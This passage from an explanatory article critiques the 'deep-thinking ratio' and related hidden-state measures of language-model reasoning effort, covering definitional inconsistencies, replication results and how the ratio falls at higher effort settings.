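The paper also describes the depth fraction inconsistently. According to the text, a lower fraction narrows the range of layers that count as deep and reduces the ratio, but under the formula a lower fraction widens the range. In the ten-layer example, "13" counts at 0.8 but not at 0.85. Anyone reproducing the results would need to know which version the software used.

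Yauw and colleagues argue that the measure labels too many tokens as deep to be informative on its own. In three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, they picked out tokens whose final hidden states had an unusually strong statistical connection with the correct answer. On average, 82 percent of these were also deep-thinking tokens, but this overlap made up only 1 to 10 percent of all deep-thinking tokens. The 82 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all tokens were deep. If that share were also about 80 percent, tokens picked at random would be deep nearly as often. Yauw and colleagues didn't test whether the ratio predicts accuracy, so their study doesn't replicate the main result.

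### The ratio falls when effort rises

A measure of effort should rise with the effort setting, but the deep-thinking ratio falls. On the 2025 AIME and GPQA Diamond, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B had its highest ratios at low effort and its lowest at high effort, even though its accuracy improved as effort increased. The weights were the same at every setting, and only the system prompt changed.

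They suggest that at higher effort the model spreads its work over more tokens, so each token needs less revision in the deep layers. This would fit the theoretical results on intermediate tokens. Another possibility is that high effort adds checks and repetitions, whose wording is easy to predict from the preceding text.

The ratio is an average per token, so it can fall while the total number of deep-thinking tokens rises. A response of 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 20 percent contains 200 deep-thinking tokens. A response of 4,000 tokens with a ratio of 10 percent contains 400, and it takes at least four times as much computation to generate.

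Measuring effort by the ratio or by the total leads to opposite conclusions about the two responses to the geometry problem. The correct response had the higher ratio, but the wrong one contained more than five times as many deep-thinking tokens (about 3,854, compared with about 708). The wrong response ended with a guess of 207 (the answer is 293) after remarks about limited time, so it is difficult to see it as the product of less work.

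Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio may not be comparable between models or effort settings. It can still be used to compare responses from one model at one setting, as Think@n does.

### Other internal measures

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures depth by finding the layer at which the entropy of the projected prediction falls below a threshold. Unlike the deep-thinking ratio, it does not compare that prediction with the final layer's, so the two measures can disagree. If an early layer gives "no" a probability of 99 percent but the final layer chooses "yes", the token could count as shallow by the entropy measure, because entropy was already low at the early layer, and deep by the deep-thinking ratio.

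*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) uses the L2 norm of the hidden states and compares how it and a set of reasoning-related features change through the layers of four Qwen3 models. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) introduces a score called StALT, which combines how much the hidden states change from token to token and from layer to layer. The paper compares StALT with a simple rule that shorter responses are more likely to be correct, and Mallappa's results suggest that every such score needs this comparison.

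*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracks how a model's uncertainty changes during a response, including whether it rises or falls steadily. Using these changes to predict correctness improved AUROC by up to 59 percent over self-certainty.

Most of these tests evaluate whether a score predicts correct answers, not whether it measures effort. A perfect predictor of correctness would give every failed attempt the lowest possible score, however much work went into it.

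Customers of closed models cannot use any measure that needs hidden states. Chen and colleagues tested only models with open weights. Anthropic could calculate the ratio for Claude, but the Claude Code users who suspected that it was thinking less could not.
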